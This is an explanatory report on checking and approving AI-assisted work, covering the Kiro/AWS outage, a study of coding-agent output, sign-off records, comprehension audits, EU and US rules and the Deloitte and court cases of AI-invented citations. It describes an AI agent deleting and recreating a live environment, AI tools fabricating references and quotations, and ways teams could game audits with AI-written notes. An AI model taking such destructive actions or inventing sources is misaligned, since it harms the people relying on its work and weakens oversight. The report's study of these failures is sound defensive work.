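In December 2025 a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The Financial Times first reported this in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, and Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh summarised the report for Reuters. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

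| | The newspaper's account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief interruption to one service, which shows customers their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in | User error: somebody had misconfigured a role, which could happen with any tool or by hand |
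| Other incidents | A second outage involving Amazon's AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's sources, who said that the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The dispute over a second outage may partly be about what counts as an outage, since according to Gizmodo, the second incident did not affect any service that AWS customers use.

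The two explanations of the cause are compatible. The role, which is the set of permissions attached to an account, was wrong, and as Amazon points out, an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But a person about to delete a live environment can hesitate or ask a colleague, while an agent may treat deletion as the quickest repair. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro chose the action, and outsiders cannot check either explanation because Amazon has not published its internal report.

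Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This means a second person checks before anyone acts on a live system. Reviewing pull requests could not have helped if the agent was working directly on the live system, as the newspaper's account suggests.

### Whether integration is the bottleneck

If agents write code faster than organisations can combine and release it, output should rise much more at the start of the process than at the end. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Together, autocomplete (which suggests code as the developer types), agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently raised the number of commits by 180%.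 Releases, which are numbered versions ready for users, rose by 30%.

The gap between these two figures looks wider than it should. The 180% includes agents that work alone, but the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for them, because such agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, the rise in commits is about 140%. The separate estimates for the other two kinds of tool show where the gains shrink:

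| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Most of the shrinkage happens before integration begins. In the right-hand column, lines of code rise to 8.4 times their earlier level but pull requests rise to only 1.65 times, a fivefold drop in the multiple. It shrinks by a further factor of about 1.4 between pull requests and releases. AI tools often write longer code than people do, which exaggerates the first drop, but the second is too small for integration to explain the whole pattern.

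The second drop doesn't isolate integration either. Demirer and colleagues counted the pull requests each developer opened, but did not separately measure how many the projects merged. Review, merging, testing the combined changes and deciding to release all lie between the last few rows. A release also contains many changes, so a team that releases every Friday makes 52 releases a year whether each contains five changes or fifty.

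The estimate for releases is also the least certain of the six. It was 29% for users of Claude Code and close to zero for users of the other two tools in that column, perhaps because different kinds of developer choose each tool.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by "weak links", the idea that a process can go only as fast as the stages people still do by hand. In their model, if the amount of work reaching a stage rises to *A* times its old level while human effort at that stage stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

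(*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly output depends on the incoming work, and *σ* measures how easily more incoming work can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which give *ρ* = −3. Doubling the incoming work then raises a stage's output by about 43%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by no more than 59%. By this estimate, a company that buys more agents without adding capacity for review, merging and release soon gets very little extra output for its money.

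The researchers call their model highly stylised and its parameters suggestive. They assume the same two values at every stage, so the model cannot show that merging is a tighter limit than review. Their data cover public projects, whose volunteers may release software for different reasons than companies do, and leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

Some evidence suggests that integration is not the bottleneck. The number of pull requests merged across GitHub has risen sharply since early 2025, so projects are managing to integrate more work. In Apple's app store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not found them, and faster merging would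 not solve either problem.

In Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises organisations to move resources to the end of the process, including merging, release and maintenance. An organisation can check whether its own work waits there by using pull request records, which give the times at which each change was ready for review, approved, merged and released. If changes typically wait three days for a reviewer, 40 minutes in the merge queue and three and a half days for the Friday release, a faster queue would save almost no time. Hiring another reviewer or releasing twice a week would save days.

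## Signing off: who approves and what the approval means

The refund rule has passed its tests, the developer has read it, and it works alongside the new tax code. The finance manager still has to decide whether the shop may use it on customers' money. To do that, they need to know what they are committing to when they press "approve".

### Three things a signature can assert

Someone who signs off on work may be stating that the required checks took place, that they understand the work, or that they accept the remaining risk for the organisation. Many organisations use a single click to record all three, but each needs its own evidence.

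| What the signature asserts | Evidence for it | Who can assert it for the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| The required checks took place | Dated results for the exact version awaiting release | The release software, which can match the results to the version |
| The signer understands the work | The signer can predict what it will do in a new case, and say why, without asking an AI system | The developer for the code, and the finance manager for its effect on customers and the accounts |
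| The organisation accepts the remaining risk | A list of known doubts, an estimate of the possible loss, and authority to accept a loss of that size | The finance manager |

People tend to notice confusion between the three after something goes wrong. If the rule gives away shirts, the finance manager may say they only confirmed that the tests had passed, while the operations manager assumed the finance manager had considered the three-for-two offer.

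Understanding is the hardest of the three to establish, and using AI can reduce it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

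The finance manager cannot read code, so a general statement that they understand the refund rule would be untrue. They can truthfully say that they know how the rule treats vouchers and special offers, and that they rely on the developer for the rest. The developer's statement is part of the evidence, but one person still owns the decision, because if both signed for it, each might rely on the other.

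### A sign-off record for the refund rule

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work and version | New refund calculation, version 214, combined with the new tax code |
| Producer | The operations manager, using the coding agent |
| Approved use | 5% of orders for one week, then 25% for two weeks. Use on all orders needs a new signature |
| Checks | All automated tests passed on version 214. The developer read the code and explained every difference from last year's refunds. I worked out eight past refunds before seeing the rule's answers, and all eight matched |
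| What I understand myself | How the rule treats discounts, vouchers and three-for-two orders |
| What I rely on others for | The developer, for how the code reads old orders and handles repeated requests |
| Known doubts | We have not decided what to do about vouchers that expired after the purchase. The software passes those returns to a member of staff |
| Loss I accept | Up to £5,000 during the trial |
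| Stop if | Any refund is larger than the payment, or two customers in a week report a wrong refund |
| Who can reverse it | The developer, who has tested going back to the old version |
| Decision | Approved, with the finance manager's name, the date and the time |

The approved use largely determines how much risk the finance manager accepts. About 220 discounted returns would go through the new rule during the trial. If a fault caused the shop to overpay £20 on each and the alerts missed it, the shop would lose £4,400. The same fault would lose it £24,000 if every customer had the new rule for those three weeks.

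An approval also applies only to the version the approver signed. If the agent changes even one line after the finance manager signs, the approval no longer covers the code that customers will use. The release software can enforce this by cancelling the approval whenever the code changes.

### When the signer must refuse

A signer who has never agreed any grounds for refusal will find it hard to invent them on the afternoon of a release. The shop could decide in advance that the finance manager must refuse if any of these is true:

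- The version awaiting release differs from the one that the developer and the tests checked.
- A required check is missing, or somebody overrode a failed check without recording why.
- The finance manager instructed the agent or edited its work.
- Nobody involved can explain, without asking the agent, what the rule does with a three-for-two order.
- The possible loss is above the £5,000 that the finance manager may accept alone.
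- Nobody has tested going back to the old version.
- The finance manager has not had time to read the evidence.

Some doubts call for a narrower approval instead. If the finance manager is worried only about voucher orders, they can approve the rule for card payments and leave the rest on the old version. The shop can then stop overpaying card customers while it settles the doubt.

Anyone who refuses approval should state the reason and name the person who will deal with it. If the managing director wants to release the rule anyway, they should sign their own record, so that the finance manager does not answer for that decision.

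### Amazon's reported rule on senior approval

An obvious response to faults in AI-assisted work is to have someone more experienced sign it off, and Amazon reportedly tried this in March 2026. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the company's shopping site had suffered four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours.

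The original report, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, drew on an email from senior vice-president Dave Treadwell and a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon already reviewed code, but a separate approval for AI-assisted work was new.

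Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its own systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

The internal documents leave room for doubt about Amazon's account. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document for the meeting, and Roytburg reports that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the later one. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell announcing temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business, about 335 systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives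 the length of these measures as 90 days.

Both accounts could be largely true. Amazon denies having a rule aimed at engineers who use AI tools, while the reset, as described, applies to changes to important systems whether or not the engineer used AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon planned the senior-approval rule and dropped it or the newspaper misread the note.

The reported rule is still worth weighing because other organisations may consider a similar one. A senior engineer may have information that neither the junior nor the AI tool has, for example that a wiki page is years out of date. Experience also partly protected the radiologists in the mammogram experiment from wrong AI suggestions.

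If only senior engineers may approve AI-assisted changes, the work falls on a few people. Suppose a company has 10 senior engineers, and its 40 junior and mid-level engineers make 200 AI-assisted changes a week. If each change takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews take about 67 hours in total. That is 1 hour 20 minutes each if all 50 engineers share the work, but 6 hours 40 minutes each if only the senior engineers do it. If AI doubles the number of changes, each senior engineer spends more than 13 hours a week on approvals, and overloaded reviewers tend to approve without comment.

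A rule of this kind also depends on people admitting that they used AI, and gives junior engineers a reason not to. As reported, the rule wouldn't have required a second senior engineer to approve a senior engineer's own AI-assisted changes. Rank is also a poor substitute for knowledge of the system being changed, since an engineer with 15 years' experience of search may know nothing about checkout.

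The reset, as described, selected changes by how important the system was, which avoids the problem of disclosure and leaves minor work alone. An organisation could combine the two ideas by requiring approval from someone who knows the affected system, but only for changes that could do serious harm. That person might sometimes be a mid-level engineer.

### The Linux kernel's rule on who may sign

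Thousands of people contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the project's official documentation, forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the statement it represents. The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the contribution. The version of the document in Linux kernel 7.0 also asks contributors to name the AI tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line, so the record shows both which tool helped and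 who is responsible.

Unlike the finance manager, the submitter signs as the producer, and a maintainer then decides whether to accept the code. The signature mainly identifies who vouches for the code's origin and who answers for it. It doesn't mean that anyone independent has checked the code.

The document also limits what an agent may do before a person signs. An agent that finds a bug must try to demonstrate it, write and test a fix, and say plainly what it could not test. It must leave the result for a person to review and must never send anything itself. The document's stated reason is that maintainers lose too much time to unverified reports and untested fixes.

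According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule came out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. Sasha Levin pressed for a written policy there and promised to draft one, but did not commit to enforcing it. Enforcement would be difficult because a maintainer can't tell from a signed contribution how much of it the submitter read. The rule makes clear who is responsible, but the project has to trust that the submitter understands the code.

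### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test that understanding directly. They are concerned about AI companies that use AI to build more AI. They cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work. Under Anthropic's definition, a person supervises such work, corrects its course and approves the results, but need not understand them. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more.

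In a comprehension audit, an independent party questions the people responsible for a piece of work, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. An audit goes through these steps:

1. The auditors choose a piece of work, at random or because something suggests that nobody has read it closely.
2. They study the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the team.
3. They call the team to a meeting at short notice.
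4. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
5. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal.

One person does not have to know everything, but for each important aspect somebody on the team must be able to answer. The required depth depends on the subject. The last column applies the paper's tiers to the refund rule:

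| Tier | Required understanding | Aspects covered | Equivalent for the refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Thorough | Design, the software's behaviour and the process the team followed | How the rule divides a three-for-two order, and what it does when a request arrives twice |
| Familiarity | Good familiarity and proper care | Main findings and the analysis of results | What the comparison with last year's returns found |
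| Limited | No more than the field as a whole has | The inner workings of an AI model and the root causes of its behaviour | Why the model behind the coding agent produces the code it does |

If the work fails, nothing that depends on it can be released until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have confirmed that it is closed. After repeated failures, the department loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as if it had failed. The penalties apply to the work and the department, and the company must not discipline individuals or mark them down in performance reviews.

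The paper includes an invented example, drafted by an AI system and edited by the researchers. A team has built software that tries many ways of training a model and automatically promotes the best result. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software leaves out any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where the code does this, they find that it instead gives such runs a partial score and fills in the missing measurements with typical values, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every change and all the tests had passed.

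In a second invented example, an engineer draws a mistaken conclusion from an odd test result but can explain what happened and where the reasoning was weak. The team still passes because the audit tests understanding, not judgement, so a pass doesn't mean the work is right.

### How many audits it takes

An organisation can't question people about everything, so the auditors take a sample. The earlier formula for the chance of meeting a rare fault in a small release also gives the number of randomly chosen audits an organisation needs, as long as failures are independent:

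| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A company that runs 17 audits every three months would almost certainly find out if it no longer understood 25% of its work. Seventeen clean audits are much weaker evidence that it understands nearly all of its work, because if 5% of the work would fail, all 17 would still come out clean about 42% of the time.

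### Review rates in open-source AI projects

To find out whether human attention is falling, Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI in public on GitHub. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They separated out 42 "fleet" accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter.

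| Kind of pull request | Reviewed by another person, March 2024 | Reviewed by another person, March 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines by June 2026, compared with early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78% | 79% | 46% of the earlier rate |
| AI use detected | None detected | 72% | 36% of the earlier rate |
| Fleet accounts | 48% | 24% | Lower, but based on few commented changes |

People still review most ordinary pull requests, including AI-assisted ones. The gap between the first two rows disappears when the researchers give more weight to projects with more contributors. Fleet accounts show the clearest fall, and their share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. But the researchers defined these accounts by volume alone, so some may not use AI.

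The sharp fall in comments is hard to interpret. If a typical change grows from 100 lines to 200 and the reviewer still leaves one comment, the rate per line halves even though the reviewer took as much care. Regular contributors did submit far more code, with a median increase of 183%, and the count includes automatically generated files. The rate also fell in work with no detected AI use, though the researchers could not detect every use. Bodkin and colleagues call the fall only "suggestive" of reduced attention. None of these figures measures whether reviewers understood what they approved.

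### What audits would cost, and how people could game them

Comprehension audits are a proposal that nobody has yet tried in a real organisation, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading rules as immature. They suggest a pilot of 22 audits at a leading AI company, with two full-time auditors for about three months. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting training and access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit.

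At £80 an hour, the auditors' time alone would cost about £3,600 per audit. If a refund rule might lose £10,000, auditing it would be worth the money only if the audit had more than about a 36% chance of preventing the loss. A leading AI company can justify the expense more easily, because a mistake in how it trains a model may be expensive to repair and hard to detect.

Teams could cheat by studying the work after they learn of the audit. Short notice makes this harder, and so do follow-up questions, since people who have rehearsed an answer can rarely answer a second "why?". Auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, such as notes made at the time. However, teams could easily get round this check by asking an AI system to write the notes.

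Another weakness is that the team needs only one knowledgeable person for each aspect. A department could keep one employee whose main job is to learn what the agents have produced and explain it to auditors, while the people who sign read nothing. The auditors can require anyone with a material role to attend, but the team still passes if its expert answers well. To test its sign-off, an organisation should direct at least some questions to the signer.

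Internal auditors may also come under pressure not to hold up a release, and external auditors may depend on the company for money or access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer compulsory audits by firms the company does not choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but neither promise covers testing what employees understand.

Audits catch failures, and the prospect of one may also improve reviews that nobody audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. The pilot would have trouble showing whether the same holds here, because a run of passes could mean either that people understand their work or that the questions are too easy.

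The shop could try a much smaller version once a month. Somebody from outside the team would pick one approved change at random and give the signer three new cases, and the signer would have 20 minutes to predict the results without AI. Twelve tests a year have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of approvals would fail the test, and a 72% chance if a tenth would.

### What EU law requires

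Lawyers and auditors have professional duties when they sign, but general law on approving AI output is narrower than many managers expect. The main European rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is in the EU's AI Act and covers high-risk AI systems, including many used for recruitment or credit scoring. Refund calculations aren't among the listed uses, so the rule probably wouldn't apply to the shop.

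Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how much understanding is enough.

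The article generally requires that people be able to step in, not that they approve each result. The exception is for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, for example, two qualified people would each have to confirm the match before staff turned the visitor away.

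The two people need not be very independent of each other. The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows them to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. If both look at the same blurred photograph beside the same high-confidence match, they may well make the same mistake. Hiding the system's confidence score and the first person's answer from the second person would make their checks more independent.

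EU or national law may also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

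### What US bank guidance leaves out

US banks have long had official guidance on checking the models they use to estimate credit losses, set prices and measure risk. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced the 2011 version with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bulletin from the OCC (2026), another of the three regulators, contains the same exclusion.

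If a bank used an agent to write a refund rule, the guidance would cover neither the agent nor the rule. It excludes agentic AI, and it also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory, a category that includes most refund calculations.

The Federal Reserve says that a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for any tool the guidance excludes. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, even for the models it covers, though regulators may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. An opinion piece in American Banker criticises this approach for leaving banks to decide for themselves how to handle agents. KPMG (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so more specific guidance may follow.

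In the meantime, a bank or a shop can use the guidance's idea of "effective challenge". This is critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge the work, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The finance manager has the expertise, at least on special offers, and did not instruct the agent. But if the managing director routinely overrules their refusals, they lack the standing, and their signature adds little protection.

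## Applying the four roles to reports, legal filings and accounts

The finance manager could approve the refund rule with some confidence because the shop had already tested it on last year's returns. Nobody can test a report or a legal argument this way. Somebody has to compare its claims with outside sources, usually one at a time. The four roles still apply, but checking takes up much more of people's time.

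### Checking a 40-page report

Suppose the managing director is wondering whether to charge customers for returning clothes. The operations manager has five AI agents each draft one chapter of a 40-page report. A bad decision would hurt the whole shop, so the report belongs in Tier 3 of the earlier scheme. The finance manager checks and edits it, and the managing director approves it.

The finance manager starts with a table of every claim that a reader might rely on. Software can draft the table but may leave claims out, so the finance manager compares it with a few pages of the report. Part of the table might look like this:

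| Claim in the draft | Stated source | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers returned 26,000 items last year | The shop's records | Count the returns again | Correct |
| The share of dresses returned rose by 5%, from 26% to 31% | The shop's records | Recalculate both shares and the change | The shares are right, but the rise is 5 percentage points, or 19% |
| Customers can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery | Consumer law | Read the regulation | Correct |
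| 60% of shoppers avoid shops that charge for returns | A retail survey | Open the survey and read the question | The survey covered only people under 30, so the claim is too broad |
| The head of a trade body called free returns "finished" | A news article | Find the article and the quotation | No such article exists, so the claim must go |
| A £2 charge would cut returns by a fifth | None | Ask for the reasoning and try other assumptions | A guess, which the report must label as one |

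To trace a claim, the checker finds the source, confirms that it is the one the report names, reads the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the claim as worded. Finding the source is not enough. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 AI errors in court documents, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Confirming that each source exists would therefore catch only about half of such errors. The true share could be lower, because the analysis covers only errors that somebody noticed, and an invented case is easier to notice than a wrong description.

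The finance manager needs to recalculate figures from the original records, because if the agent's spreadsheet leaves out December, any total recalculated from it will too.

As editor, the finance manager then has to reconcile the chapters. Suppose returns cost the shop £182,000 last year, and customers sent back 26,000 items in 13,000 parcels. One chapter gives the cost as £7 an item and another as £14 a parcel, and both are correct. The agent that drafted the last chapter took the £7 figure and recommended a charge of £7 a parcel to cover the cost, which would raise £91,000, half of what the shop needs. A single list of definitions and key figures for all five chapters would help the editor spot this error. Editing can also make a true claim false, for example by changing "most customers under 30" to "most customers", so altered claims need checking again.

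The hours below are illustrative and assume five claims a page, or 200 in all. An organisation should use its own timings instead.

| Role | Holder | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Operations manager | Instructs the agents, reads the drafts and removes obvious faults | 6 |
| Verification | Finance manager | Checks 60 figures at 3 minutes each, 100 claims from outside sources at 6 minutes, 10 quotations at 3 minutes, and 30 forecasts or recommendations at 10 minutes | 18.5 |
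| Integration | Finance manager | Reconciles the chapters and rechecks whatever the editing changed | 5 |
| Sign-off | Managing director | Reads the report and the list of failed claims, and traces five claims of their own choosing | 2.5 |

Verification takes more than half of the 32 hours, and most of that goes on the 100 claims from outside sources. The finance manager could save time by checking a random 30 of them, but as with comprehension audits, a clean sample is only weak evidence against rare errors. If 3 of the 100 claims were false, the sample would miss all three about 34% of the time. If 8 were false, it would miss them all only about 5% of the time.

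Sampling is defensible for background claims, where one error would not change the decision. The finance manager might check all 25 outside claims that the recommendation depends on, plus a random 25 of the other 75, which would take 5 hours instead of 10. If the sample turned up an invented source, rather than just a misspelt name, they would have to check the rest, because an agent that has invented one source may well have invented others.

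### The Deloitte report for the Australian government

From December 2024 to June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system that an Australian government department uses to enforce the conditions on welfare payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes how Deloitte's report cited academic work that does not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version leaves out more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes.

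That version also disclosed that Deloitte had used tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which the original had not mentioned (BusinessNow.mt, *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian Government*). Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 (CFO Dive), about 22% of the fee. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter does not identify which processes, so the last column of this table is a judgement about what would have worked.

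| Stage | What is known | Check that could have caught the false references |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Deloitte used AI tools and did not at first disclose them | The author opens every source before citing it |
| Verification | Deloitte's staff did not follow its review processes | A second person looks up every reference and searches the judgment for the quotation |
| Integration | The correction included a rewritten reference list | An editor compares the footnotes with the list, though an invented book that appears in both would pass |
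| Sign-off | Deloitte issued the report | The approver asks for the results of the reference check and refuses to sign without them |
| Acceptance by the client | The department published the report | The department looks up a random sample of references |

The verification check matters most, and it needs no knowledge of welfare law, because anyone with a library catalogue can find out in a few minutes whether a book exists. Yet it was a welfare academic outside both organisations who noticed the errors, according to a media enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The enquiry questioned a book that the report cited with page numbers, which make a reference look as though somebody has read it.

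The client department could have protected itself with little effort by checking a random sample of the references. If one reference in ten is false, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one false reference. If Deloitte had disclosed its use of AI, the department would have had a reason to make this check, but the check would still have been necessary.

Corrections need checking too. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the version published in October 2025 needed further corrections, and the department replaced it in February 2026.

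### What courts require of lawyers

The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is a leading English judgment on AI-drafted legal work. A homeless man had challenged a council's failure to house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister had signed a written argument that relied on a case called El Gendi. That case does not exist, but its citation number belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates, so a checker who confirmed only that the number was real would have missed the error.

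The argument also included a false claim about a real law, that the Housing Act requires councils to provide accommodation during a review. The relevant section only allows them to do so. Someone would have had to read the section to find this mistake.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty, just as they do when they rely on a trainee's work. The court also expects heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers comply. Its powers include costs orders, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

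Courts in the United States have taken a similar position. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen false or misrepresented citations. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* quotes the court's rule that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". The rule applies regardless of how the citation was produced. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations in this case.

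Some courts also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, but Florida has abandoned this approach. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced several local courts' slightly different disclosure rules with a single statewide rule. Since June 2026, anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Local courts may no longer require separate statements about AI.

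England may take a similar course. The Civil Justice Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper, proposes no further rules for documents that name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the council would make an exception for trial witness statements, for which lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI.

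The argument for disclosure is that it would show judges and opponents which filings to examine most closely. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist interviewed in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), expects such labels to become useless once nearly every filing needs one. "Made with AI" labels on code have the same weakness. A duty to check every citation avoids this problem because it applies to every filing.

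Professional bodies also put duties on managers. The American Bar Association, in Formal Opinion 512 as quoted by the legal data company Vaquill (2026), tells lawyers who run firms to set clear policies on the use of generative AI. It also says that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Even specialist legal tools need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up real documents before answering.

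#### How many cases there are

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about made-up AI content. Vaquill reports that it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US cases involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026. A separate British list passed 100 suspected and confirmed cases later that month, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

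Only 116 of the 587 US entries for lawyers record a professional sanction, and some of the others record no more than a warning. The entries can't be used to estimate how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many lawyers file such documents without trouble. Some of the growth in entries may come from judges and opponents checking filings more closely.

#### Where the checking broke down

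In several cases the lawyers had some form of review, but nobody read the sources. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner drafted text with ChatGPT, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. Each left the checking to the other, and the court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafter $10,000.

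The lead lawyer argued that only one of the 58 cases in the document was false. A random check of 20 cases would have had only a 34% chance of including it, so lawyers can't rely on sampling. The other side then found 14 places where cited cases did not support the firm's claims.

A New York lawyer used AI for the review as well. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), he put a document through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, which he could have done in any legal database. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. After he had filed false citations three times, the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial and later ordered the lawyer to pay almost $39,000 in fees and costs.

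Finding an error is also of little use if nobody checks the correction. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

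Courts have made the same mistakes. A law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used AI to draft an order, and the court issued a version that cited a non-existent case and statements from fictitious people. The court said this draft should never have gone on the record. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court gave the case to a different judge in October 2026. Like the shop, a court can reduce this risk by releasing only the exact version the approver signed.

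### Entering, reviewing and posting a transaction

Accounts are easier to check than reports because they come with a simple automatic test. Bookkeepers record each transaction as equal debits and credits, so the software can reject an entry whose two sides differ. Suppose the shop buys shelves for £1,200, including £200 of tax that it can reclaim. An agent reads the supplier's invoice and drafts this entry:

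| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Shop equipment | £1,000 | |
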